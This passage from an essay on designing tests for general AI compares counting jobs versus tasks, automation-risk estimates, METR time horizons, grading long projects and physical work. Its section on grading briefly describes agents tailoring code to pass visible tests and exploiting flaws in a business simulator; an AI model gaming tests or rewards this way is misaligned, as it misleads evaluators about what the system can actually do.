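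Artistic work is better represented. Illustration, animation and music make up a large part of the Remote Labor Index, and composing music alone accounts for about 6% of it. However, the test is whether a client would accept the result, which is a sensible way to judge an advertising jingle but a poor way to judge a poem that someone writes for a funeral.

A designer could instead draw tasks from national time-use surveys, in which people keep diaries of their day, including housework, care and hobbies. Brunswik drew situations from his student's routine in much the same way. Hours don't measure value either, since people spend many of them on chores they would gladly give up, but the diaries would at least include tasks that nobody pays for.

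## Counting whole jobs or single tasks

A designer who samples paid work also has to decide whether to count whole jobs or separate pieces of work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index count separate pieces, such as a slide deck or an animation. Employers usually hire someone for a whole job, however, and a system that does well by one count can do badly by the other.

### The employment test

Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, wanted to count jobs. In a 2005 paper, which Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* quotes at length, he suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". AI programs would have to do the jobs people ordinarily do, and progress would be the fraction of those jobs they perform acceptably. He gave a sample of 22 jobs from an American listing service, including paralegal, dishwasher, geographer and marriage counsellor. He anticipated that colleagues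 might find the test far too difficult, and answered that humans do all of these jobs.

Nilsson's test requires the versatility of a whole workforce, which no single person has and most definitions of AGI don't require. But Nilsson wrote of "AI programs" in the plural, so 22 specialised programs could pass together without any of them being general. He also left open whether a job that millions of people hold, such as retail salesperson, counts for more than a rare one, such as geographer.

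The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter could mean most jobs, most tasks, most working hours or most of the wage bill. The charter's words "highly autonomous" suggest it means jobs, since a worker who needs somebody to hand over each task isn't very autonomous, but the charter doesn't say so.

Suppose an economy has ten jobs, each made up of ten equally valuable tasks. System A can do nine of the ten tasks in every job. System B can do every task in four of the jobs and none in the other six. If we count tasks, A can do 90% of the work and B can do 40%, so only A can do most of it. If we count whole jobs, A can do none and B can do four, so B ranks higher, but neither system can do most of the jobs.

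### What a task list leaves out

Counting tasks requires a way to divide jobs into them, and researchers usually use the divisions in O\*NET, the database that GDPval's designers also used. According to *Automation and the future of work* (Osborne and Frey, 2018), it contains about 20,000 task descriptions, which is a little over 20 per occupation. The entry for forest firefighters listed 21 tasks when Emptywheel's *The Future of Work Part 4* (2017) reproduced part of it, including rescuing fire victims, connecting hoses, patrolling burned areas for hot spots and teaching the public about fire prevention.

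A firefighter also has to decide whether to connect the hoses or look for a missing person first, and to change the plan when the wind turns. The list includes the activities but not how to choose between them. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) needed data on the order in which people do their tasks for *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, and found that O\*NET doesn't record it.

Recovery from error is also hard to list, because people often discover a mistake in one task while doing another. An accountant who discovers in December that a ledger entry from April was wrong has to trace everything it affected. Coordination appears in some job entries, such as the one for chief executives, but in most jobs people coordinate as part of other tasks, for example by warning a colleague that the figures will be late.

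A job also includes responsibility for the result. OpenAI's *Built for Broad Benefit* describes setting direction, making trade-offs and taking responsibility as human roles that become more important as AI improves. If people keep those roles, AI could do most of the tasks in an economy but few of the whole jobs. A tester could add "decide what to do next" to a list of tasks, but could observe it only while the rest of the job was going on.

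How much work a benchmark seems to cover also depends on the size of the tasks one counts. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* notes that O\*NET describes the same work in general, more specific and very job-specific terms. GDPval's coverage, for example, looks sparse if one counts specific tasks but fairly good if one counts broad work activities.

### How 47% became 9%

The best-known dispute over jobs and tasks comes from economics. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated what share of US jobs computers could take over. Together with machine learning researchers, they looked at the O\*NET tasks for 70 occupations and labelled an occupation automatable only if they considered all of its tasks automatable. They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine O\*NET ratings, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation, and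 used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. Occupations above 70% counted as high-risk and accounted for 47% of US employment.

This method gives everyone in an occupation the same risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, objected that people with the same job title often do different things. Their "task-based" approach reused Frey and Osborne's probabilities instead of asking experts to rate tasks afresh. They estimated how these probabilities relate to the tasks that individual workers report in an international survey, then calculated a new probability for each worker. The high-risk share fell to 9% in the US, which was also the average for 21 OECD countries. They attribute the drop to work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with people face to face, which workers do even in occupations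 that Frey and Osborne rated high-risk.

The cut-off at 70% makes such differences look larger. Suppose an occupation has 100 clerks with an average risk of 71%. If they are all assigned the average, all 100 are at high risk. If the survey puts 20 of them at 95% and the other 80 at 65%, the average is still 71% but only 20 are at high risk. Osborne and Frey report that a later OECD study found 14% of jobs above 70% and another 32% between 50% and 70%. The choice of cut-off clearly matters a great deal, since a cut-off at 50% would have raised that study's headline figure from 14% to 46%. The closeness to 47% is partly luck, because the study also covered countries other than the US.

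Osborne and Frey doubt that the work of cashiers or taxi drivers varies much from one employer to another. They also object, fairly, that Arntz and colleagues used workers' sex, education and income as inputs, so a female taxi driver with a doctorate appears safer from self-driving cars than a man with decades in the job. Their claim that their own model reproduces the expert labels more accurately than the OECD's is a weaker defence, because the labels are opinions. All three studies depend on those 70 judgments, and none tested a machine on a task.

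The 47% and 9% figures are both shares of jobs, not tasks. The 9% figure is lower because a closer look at what workers do revealed more obstacles to replacing them. Counting tasks instead would often make AI look better, as it did for system A.

### Twenty tasks at 95%

If a job has 20 tasks and a system does each one correctly 95% of the time, its task score is 95%. If the failures are independent, it does all 20 correctly only 36% of the time (0.95^20). To do so 90% of the time, it would have to be about 99.5% reliable on each task.

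Independence and the lack of a second chance are both strong assumptions. The table shows how the same system performs when these assumptions change.

| Assumption | Chance that all 20 tasks succeed |
|---|---|
| Independent failures, no second attempt | 36% |
| No failures on half of all days, 90% reliability per task on the others | 56% |
| All tasks succeed or fail together | 95% |
| The system notices half of its failures and retries once | 59% |
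| The system notices every failure and retries once | 95% |
| A person catches and fixes four out of five errors | 82% |

Clustered failures spoil fewer days because several fall on the same day. If exactly one failure occurred every day instead, the system would never complete the job, despite its 95% reliability on single tasks. Retries help only if the system notices its mistake and doesn't repeat it. A test that scores single tasks usually gives no credit for noticing mistakes, although here it raises the chance of completing the job from 36% to 95%.

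Help from a person also raises the success rate, but the rate then measures how well the person and the AI system do together. A reviewer who has to read the output of all 20 tasks is still doing a substantial part of the job.

An employee with the same 95% reliability on each task would also complete all 20 without error on only 36% of days. That employee would probably keep the job, because many errors do little harm and colleagues catch others. Requiring 20 perfect tasks is therefore too strict for most jobs. A fairer test would compare the AI system with people doing the whole job, including the errors that ordinary employees leave uncorrected.

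### When one weak task spoils the result

In some work, a single failure ruins the whole result. Economists describe this with the *O-ring model*, which Michael Kremer published in 1993 and named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe but can still spoil the whole dinner by missing one.

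*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the model to AI by multiplying the quality of all the tasks in a job. A system that does nine of a job's ten tasks perfectly and fails completely at the tenth averages 90%, but it produces nothing of value on its own. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the rest and does them better. Partial automation can therefore raise workers' incomes, and adding up task scores overstates how many people machines will displace.

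Demirer and colleagues reach a more favourable result for machines, because they allow retries. In their model, a worker hands several consecutive steps to AI, checks only the final output and sends it back until it is acceptable. If one attempt takes t minutes of the worker's time and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × …)

The job with 20 tasks would need 1/0.36, or about 2.8, attempts on average. At ten minutes per attempt, that is 28 minutes of human time, which is a large saving if the job would otherwise take all day. In one of their examples, a three-step process takes 35.4 units of time if each step is assigned to a person or AI based on which would take less time on that step in isolation. It takes 15.6 if AI does all three, even though AI succeeds at the middle step only 30% of the time.

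The saving depends on a person being able to recognise a bad result at the end without checking the steps in between, and on failures doing no harm. Those conditions may hold for a draft report, but not for a series of emails that have already gone to clients.

The order of the steps in a job can matter as much as their difficulty. Demirer and colleagues describe four steps, two that AI does fairly well and two that it does badly. If the two kinds alternate, the cheapest plan uses no AI, but if the two steps AI does better are next to each other, AI does both and a single check covers them. Half the steps suit AI in either case, so an unordered list of tasks can't show how much of the job AI would take over.

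They find similar patterns in actual use. The steps people hand to AI tend to be consecutive, and people use AI less where the suitable steps are scattered. A language model supplied the order of the O\*NET tasks, which is a weakness, but the results also held for business processes whose order practitioners had documented.

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) classifies jobs by how costly it is to separate one task from the rest. AI can take over a task in a weak bundle, leaving a person with a narrower job, but in a strong bundle it can only help the person who does all the tasks. A summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance gives radiology as an example of a strong bundle. Besides reading scans, radiologists talk to patients, consult surgeons and decide hard cases. The specialty is still hiring at record levels a decade after the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton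 warned that machines would displace it.

This suggests that tasks are a reasonable unit for weak bundles but a misleading one for strong ones. But the model has only two tasks, and AI can take over only one of them, so it doesn't cover the kind of system that AGI claims are about, which could do both tasks and manage the connection between them.

### What each unit is good for

Tasks are much easier to test than whole jobs, because a tester can give the same task to many systems and people, repeat it, and see where an attempt went wrong. Mertens and Thompson estimate that in mid-2024 AI models completed about half of the tasks that take people three to four hours, and that by late 2025 they completed about 65%. They projected success rates of 80–95% on most text-based tasks by 2029, at a minimally sufficient quality. Their data end before the models of 2026, so the projection may already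 be too slow. The gap between 80% and 95% widens in a job with 20 independent tasks, where the chance of completing them all is 1% at 80% reliability and 36% at 95%.

One reason to count whole jobs is that employers and the public think in terms of jobs. amistrongeryet argues in *Beyond the Turing Test* that the key question about AI is now whether it can "hold down a job". Someone who hears that a machine can do most human work will probably imagine it replacing a colleague, including the work that no task list mentions. A job also tests whether a system can set priorities and clean up after itself, which is hard to see when a tester hands over one well-described task at a time.

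There is far less evidence about whole jobs than about single tasks. A good trial would put an agent in a job for months, with unannounced requests and the consequences of its own mistakes to deal with, and compare its results with those of people in the same job. Even when Epoch AI tried models on its own work, it tested them one task at a time. High scores on separate tasks are therefore weak evidence that a system could do the whole job, especially when people chose the tasks, supplied the context and checked the results.

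### Jobs change around the tool

Employers also redesign jobs to suit machines, which makes the job an unstable unit. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, observes that a new technology often transforms a whole process instead of doing what people did. Frey and Osborne give the example of Kiva Systems, whose warehouse robots found their way by reading barcode stickers on the floor, so they didn't have to learn to navigate an ordinary warehouse as a person would. Someone forecasting employment should count this as automation, but it is much weaker evidence of generality, because people adapted the warehouse to the robots.

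Jobs have changed a lot while keeping the same titles. The economist David Autor found that 64.5% of the tasks that disappeared from jobs in his data between 1977 and 2018 were routine, while 75.6% of the new ones were abstract, according to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*. A machine that had mastered a job as it was in 1977 might have been unable to do the same job in 2018.

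AI may be causing a similar shift. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) reports that among ChatGPT work messages that match a particular occupation's tasks, 43.5% concern an occupation other than the user's own. On Upwork, job postings that involve AI more often combine tasks that clients rarely requested together before. Chinese job advertisements also increasingly mix technical duties with coordination and compliance, although *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (2026) warns that stock phrases could explain the pattern. It is less clear whether jobs will become broader or narrower, and either can happen in Demirer and colleagues' model.

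A designer who counts jobs can keep using the job descriptions from one stated date. Scores then stay comparable from year to year, but fewer and fewer people hold the jobs being tested. Task lists also go out of date, though probably more slowly, because a task can move from one job to another without changing much.

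## Including projects that last days or weeks

A designer who can't give an agent a job for months can still include long projects. An audit, a scientific study or a new piece of software can occupy a skilled person for weeks. Such projects are hard largely because the person has to keep track of earlier decisions and redo the work that depended on a bad one. Few test batteries contain anything that long. The median project in the Remote Labor Index took a professional 11.5 hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, produces the best-known measurements of task length. Most of the original tasks behind those measurements took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*.

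### What a long task costs

Suppose a designer wants 100 tasks of 40 hours each and has three people do every task to measure how long it takes. That requires 100 × 40 × 3 = 12,000 hours, about six years of full-time work for one person. At $100 an hour, that costs $1.2 million before any AI system attempts a task. If half of the attempts fail and the designer wants three successes per task, the cost can double.

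METR paid its human testers extra for speed or success, but some attempts still failed, according to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's first paper on the subject. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours. Nobody can finish a 40-hour task within that limit, so its length would have to be a guess.

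Testing the AI systems is expensive too. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes a benchmark of long programming projects in which one run of one of the largest tasks cost $2,600 and lasted 19 days. Many other software benchmarks limit spending to around $1–10. With six attempts per task, the number METR uses, 100 tasks that large would cost $1.56 million per model, and the model might be out of date before the results were ready. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

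Somebody also has to build each project, confirm that it is possible and write a grading scheme that accepts every good solution. One broken project out of ten can move the score by up to ten percentage points, while one broken question among a thousand short ones hardly changes it. Small sets also give imprecise estimates. If a system completes 5 of 10 projects, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 76%.

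### METR's time horizon

METR uses tasks of many lengths to measure a system's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the system completes with a stated probability. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), using two existing sets of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST, and 66 new, shorter tasks. The tasks ranged from one second to 16 hours and came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has since enlarged the set.

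METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current method. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt most of the tasks with generally the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes four hours and another takes nine, the task counts as six hours (the square root of 4 × 9). METR uses estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable times for them.

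The agents then attempt the tasks, and METR fits a curve to each agent's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is the same S-shaped curve that Zhou and colleagues fitted, with the logarithm of task length in place of their demand rating. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% horizon:

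t₈₀ = h / 4^(1/β)

If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

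METR counts a piece of work as one task only if nobody can trivially split it into independent parts. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are therefore a one-hour task done a thousand times. Debugging a complex system is closer to a true long task, because each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

### How uncertain the longest horizons are

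The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to around 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months. By early 2026 it had reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, though Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take that number literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, which is closer to the recent rate, that interval spans more than a year of progress.

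Cotra explains that the set contained few very long tasks, and their human times were more often guesses. Opus 4.6 could also do most of the tasks, which left too few failures to show where its limit was. In May 2026, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the estimate.

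The choice of statistical model matters more as fewer tasks remain that are hard enough to test the newest systems. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% (*Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026). The estimates of how long tasks take humans are another source of error. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the data are much better for tracking the rate of progress than for estimating how long a task a system can do today.

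In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the original ones. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

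That doesn't match an earlier figure for Astra. In September, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, put its time horizon at 12 hours for 50% reliability and 70 minutes for 80%. METR's horizon page doesn't confirm either number, because its last listed update, in May, came before Astra's release. A 40-hour week is a little over three times 12 hours. Given the interval for Opus 4.6, the choice of long tasks alone could produce a gap of that size.

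### Whether a long task is a chain of short ones

If long tasks were only short ones strung together, a designer could leave them out and calculate the result. The simplest such model gives a system the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. It is the earlier job of 20 independent tasks, cut into much thinner slices. A system that completes half of all tasks of length h would complete a quarter of those twice as long, and in general

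P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

With a constant failure rate, the chance of success is 80% when t/h = log₂(1/0.8) = 0.32, so the 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with Huxiu's figures for Astra and with METR's results for two older models, as listed in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | 80% horizon at a constant failure rate |
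|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 | 30 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 | 44 min |
| GPT-6 Astra (unconfirmed) | 12 h | 70 min | 0.10 | 3 h 52 min |

All three ratios are well below 0.32. METR's choice of curve doesn't seem to be the reason, because a logistic curve with the same slope at the 50% point would have a ratio of 0.37.

A low ratio means that success falls more gradually with task length than it would at a constant failure rate. GPT-5's fitted curve gives it an 87% chance of completing a 14-minute task, compared with 93% at a constant failure rate. For a nine-hour task, the curve gives it a 24% chance, compared with 6%.

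The most likely explanation for the low ratios is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose a system has a constant failure rate within each of two equally common kinds of task, with a 50% horizon of one hour on one kind and 16 hours on the other. Across all tasks, its 50% horizon is about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 0.22, the same as o3's. GPT-5 always passes some tasks and always fails others of similar length, which is consistent with this explanation. The low ratios therefore rule out a single failure rate for all tasks, but not a constant rate within one kind of task.

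Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, though it rose fairly steadily elsewhere. If the chance of failure per minute were constant, a system that completed 98% of two-minute tasks would complete 74% of 30-minute ones. Fithian also points out that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

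A designer can't predict how a system will do on week-long projects from its record on short tasks. The result depends on which kinds of difficulty the projects contain, so the designer has to include some week-long projects in the test to find out.

### Grading a project without an answer key

A program can check the results of METR's original tasks. A business plan or a research programme has no answer key, and two good ones may have little in common. Designers have to grade such projects by some substitute for an answer key, or choose projects for which a substitute works.

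For software, the usual substitute is a hidden set of tests, which run the agent's program on inputs the agent never saw. If an agent can see all the tests, it may write code that passes them and does little else. Hidden tests that combine several features catch some of this, and the gap between the visible and hidden pass rates shows how much the agent tailored its code to the visible tests. SWE-Marathon is a set of 20 long engineering tasks, including building compilers and copying whole web applications. According to ZenML, each solution has to pass several layers of checks. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) extends the set to building an entire software product. But tests of a program's behaviour don't show whether another engineer could maintain the code or whether anyone wanted the product.

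MirrorCode gets around the lack of an answer key by having agents rebuild existing programs. The agent can't see the original source code or use the internet, and its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including hidden ones. The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes this would take a human engineer 2–17 weeks without AI help. The best version of gotree got one of 2,001 tests wrong, so it strictly failed the task. Epoch AI reasonably treats it as near-perfect, but a pass mark of 100% would give it the same score as an empty file.

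Even the low end of the 2–17 week estimate is 80 working hours, several times METR's 50% time horizon for the previous model, Opus 4.6. That estimate is a judgment, not a measurement, and one success on one program doesn't establish a 50% success rate. The task was still clearly long, and it was unusually well defined because the original program determines what the new one should do.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July that the hardest MirrorCode tasks were still unsolved, but that progress had been fast. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could manage only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility. Epoch AI's public ranking now leaves out the small programs and allows each attempt seven days, so an attempt that needed 19 days would fail.

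The original programs are open source, so models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for this. Models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed on some they had apparently seen. Memorisation therefore can't explain most of the results, though it may have helped. By design, MirrorCode doesn't test deciding what to build, and much of a real software project consists of finding out what the users need.

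Rubrics work for a wider range of projects. A rubric is a list of criteria, each worth points, that a person or another model can check. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI systems have done well on benchmarks without a matching economic effect because few benchmarks measure sustained performance on valuable professional work. Their benchmark uses long tasks from such work, with outcomes a grader can verify.

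LLM Reference's *Agents' Last Exam* lists a best score of 75.8%, which Google DeepMind computed itself in November 2026 using 122 tasks, its own harness and a five-hour limit. The score is an average of rubric scores, so it doesn't show what share of the projects were finished. A system that fully completed 76% of the projects and got nothing on the rest would score about the same as one that met 76% of the criteria on every project and finished none. The second system might be useless to a client who needs a working result. A good solution that the rubric's writers didn't foresee can also score too low.

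When the task is to run a simulated business, the tester doesn't need a list of grading criteria. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays bills for a simulated year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Profit depends on consistency over thousands of small decisions, and a bad decision can cause losses months later. But the customers and suppliers are only as realistic as the simulator. An agent can make money by exploiting a flaw in it, such as a supplier that accepts any price, and luck can outweigh skill unless the tester repeats the whole year many times.

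Testing an AI on a real business avoids the flaws of a simulator, but the test is hard to repeat. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. It fell behind on the rent, approved leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months. These mistakes are revealing, but new shops often lose money under human managers too, so a fair comparison would need several shops run by AI and several run by people.

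The remaining option is to ask experts to judge the work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR did this in its November update. Models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Experts can give credit for a good idea that no rubric anticipated, but their judgment is slow and expensive to get, and researchers who build evaluations may be stricter about them than most employers.

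### From tidy software to messy work

METR acknowledges that its tasks come with full instructions and clear criteria for success, while most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. In its original paper, agents did worse on the messier tasks. Software that passes its tests may still not be good enough to use, and later work found that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

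Data from inside AI companies suggest that the drop is large. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how the company's own researchers used coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. That would put their 50% horizon at roughly three hours on this work, compared with about a week for Astra on METR's tasks. Hong's tests on Epoch AI's own work also suggest a large drop, since no model did that work to the standard of an employee.

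Naam (2026) concludes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons badly overstate what AI can do. He estimated METR-style 80% horizons from a general index of AI capabilities, and the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. A separate comparison with September's most capable model implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

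The direction of the gap is convincing, but its size is doubtful. Naam's long horizons are extrapolations, not METR measurements. If Huxiu's figure of 70 minutes for Astra is right, it is about six times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam also discusses the objection that some real tasks may be impossible, which would greatly affect an 80% horizon. If nobody could do 15% of the tasks, a system would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

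The hours may not be comparable either. METR says its two-hour tasks would take a new hire or freelancer two hours, and that someone who already knew the project would be faster. If OpenAI's figures refer to researchers working on their own code, two hours of their work could equal considerably more on METR's scale. Part of the gap would then come from how well the people being timed knew the project, rather than from the messiness of the work.

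It is less clear whether AI systems are improving at the same rate on messy work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential growth, from different starting points, in other kinds of task, including self-driving and operating a computer, though the data for many of these were weaker than for software. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. Four months at one company is too little to establish a trend, but evidence of this kind would show whether the growth carries over to messy work.

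Performance varies widely even within a single field. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. METR expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. Anyone who claims that a system can handle week-long projects therefore has to specify which projects, and a set of tests for generality needs long projects from outside software, even though software projects are the easiest to grade.

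## Including physical work

Software projects are the easiest long projects to grade, but electricians, nurses and cooks do much of their work with their hands. Most current definitions of AGI leave out physical work, though early ideas of a general machine included it.

### From fixing cars to working at a computer

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and tell jokes, but also grease a car and get into fights, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that AGI at first meant a computer that could do anything a person can, including making coffee or fixing a car. Most of the field then narrowed this to anything a person can do at a computer, and more recently to most of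 the economically valuable tasks a person can do there.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that definitions of general AI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. This difficulty is part of *Moravec's paradox*, which the roboticist Hans Moravec described in 1988. Machines struggle with tasks people find easy, such as folding laundry, but can often easily do things people find hard, such as complex calculations. Moravec argued that perception and movement feel effortless to us because evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to refine them, far longer than it has had to refine abstract reasoning.

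A shortage of data adds to the problem. Language models learned from text that people had already written, but robot developers often have to produce their own examples. An interview in Scientific American describes the usual method, in which someone remotely guides a robot through the same task hundreds of times and developers train a model on the recordings.

Moravec's paradox explains why physical tasks dropped out of the definitions, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. Dropping tasks because machines fail at them makes a definition easier to meet. ARC Prize does the opposite by picking puzzles that are hard for machines. In both cases, the choice of tasks depends on how well machines do them.

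### Tests with and without a body

Some tests still require physical skill. In the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. In *When will the first general AI system be devised*, users of the forecasting site Metaculus predict when a system will meet a list of criteria, including assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions.

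| Test or definition | Physical requirement | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee test | make coffee in an unfamiliar home | number of homes not stated |
| Metaculus question | assemble a model car | one demonstration |
| Levels of AGI | none, though physical skill adds to generality | most cognitive tasks |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | moving a mouse pointer (1 point of 100) | a score of 100% |

The coffee test is the better test of generality, because a robot can't rehearse in a kitchen it has never seen. A single demonstration with a known model kit is much weaker evidence, because developers could keep trying until the robot succeeds. A robot that succeeds in one out of ten attempts on average has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20. But assembling the model car is only one of the Metaculus criteria. The system also has to pass a demanding Turing test, in which judges try to identify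 it as the machine, and show competence in a range of fields.

### How much work the exclusion removes

In 2020, the economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home. They used O\*NET survey answers to rule out occupations in which, for example, most people work outdoors every day. The remaining jobs pay more on average, so they accounted for 46% of wages. Defining AGI by jobs like these would therefore leave out 63% of jobs and 54% of wages.

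OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work" and doesn't mention computers. If we measure value by wages and count whole jobs, a system that outperformed people at every job on Dingel and Neiman's list would still fall short of "most". But many physical jobs include desk work, such as a nurse's notes or a builder's invoices. Suppose all jobs have the same hours and desk work takes up a quarter of the hours in the jobs that people can't do from home. Work at a computer would then make up 37 + 0.25 × 63, or about 53% of all hours. If desk work took up only a tenth of those hours, the figure would be about 43%.

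The 37% is only a rough guide to the physical share of work, because it measures where people can work. A receptionist may have to be at the front desk without doing anything physically difficult. The figure also leaves out unpaid work, such as cleaning a home or looking after a child, much of which is physical.

### The mind and its motors

The main argument for excluding physical tasks is that a test of intelligence should measure the mind and not the body. A person who loses the use of their arms doesn't become less intelligent. If a robot drops a cup because its fingers can't feel pressure, a better language model may not help. Any score on a physical task depends on both the model and the robot.

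Results also depend on how the model controls the robot. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose. A designer who tests only desk work doesn't have to choose a robot and a control method, and other researchers can repeat the test without buying the same machine.

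The argument for including physical tasks is that controlling a body is a large part of human intelligence. To carry a full cup across a room, a person has to judge its weight, choose a grip, predict how the coffee will move and correct the grip if the cup slips. The muscles only carry out these decisions. Someone who can't use their arms can usually direct a helper through making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which takes a good understanding of objects and space. The example of paralysis therefore doesn't support leaving out all physical tasks.

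Some robot failures clearly come from a lack of this kind of understanding. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated test in which a model recognised a pot but gripped it awkwardly. After a hint to use the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both arms. The arms hadn't changed, so the model had failed at first because it didn't know how to hold a pot.

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model often had difficulty determining whether an action had worked or why it had failed, and it could lose track of changes it had caused, such as leaving a refrigerator open. A set of tests without physical tasks could miss these failures, which would matter even if a robot's motors worked perfectly.

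The case for testing fine motor control is weaker. In the same study, Astra could handle objects with a humanoid robot while a separate, much faster controller moved the robot's legs. People don't consciously direct each muscle when they walk either. But the Levels of AGI scale rates what a whole system can do, so a tester who counts such a controller as part of the system should also credit the system with the controller's skill.

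### People at the controls

One way to separate the mind from the motors is to have people operate the same robot remotely. If people do a set of tasks first with their own hands and then through the robot, the AI system's shortfall against people divides into

(own hands − remote operation) + (remote operation − AI)

Suppose people complete 95% of household tasks with their own hands and 70% by operating a robot, while the AI system completes 40% with the same robot. The robot and its controls account for 25 points of the 55-point gap, and the AI for the other 30. If no operator can complete a task with the robot, the AI's failure at that task is probably due more to the robot than to the AI.

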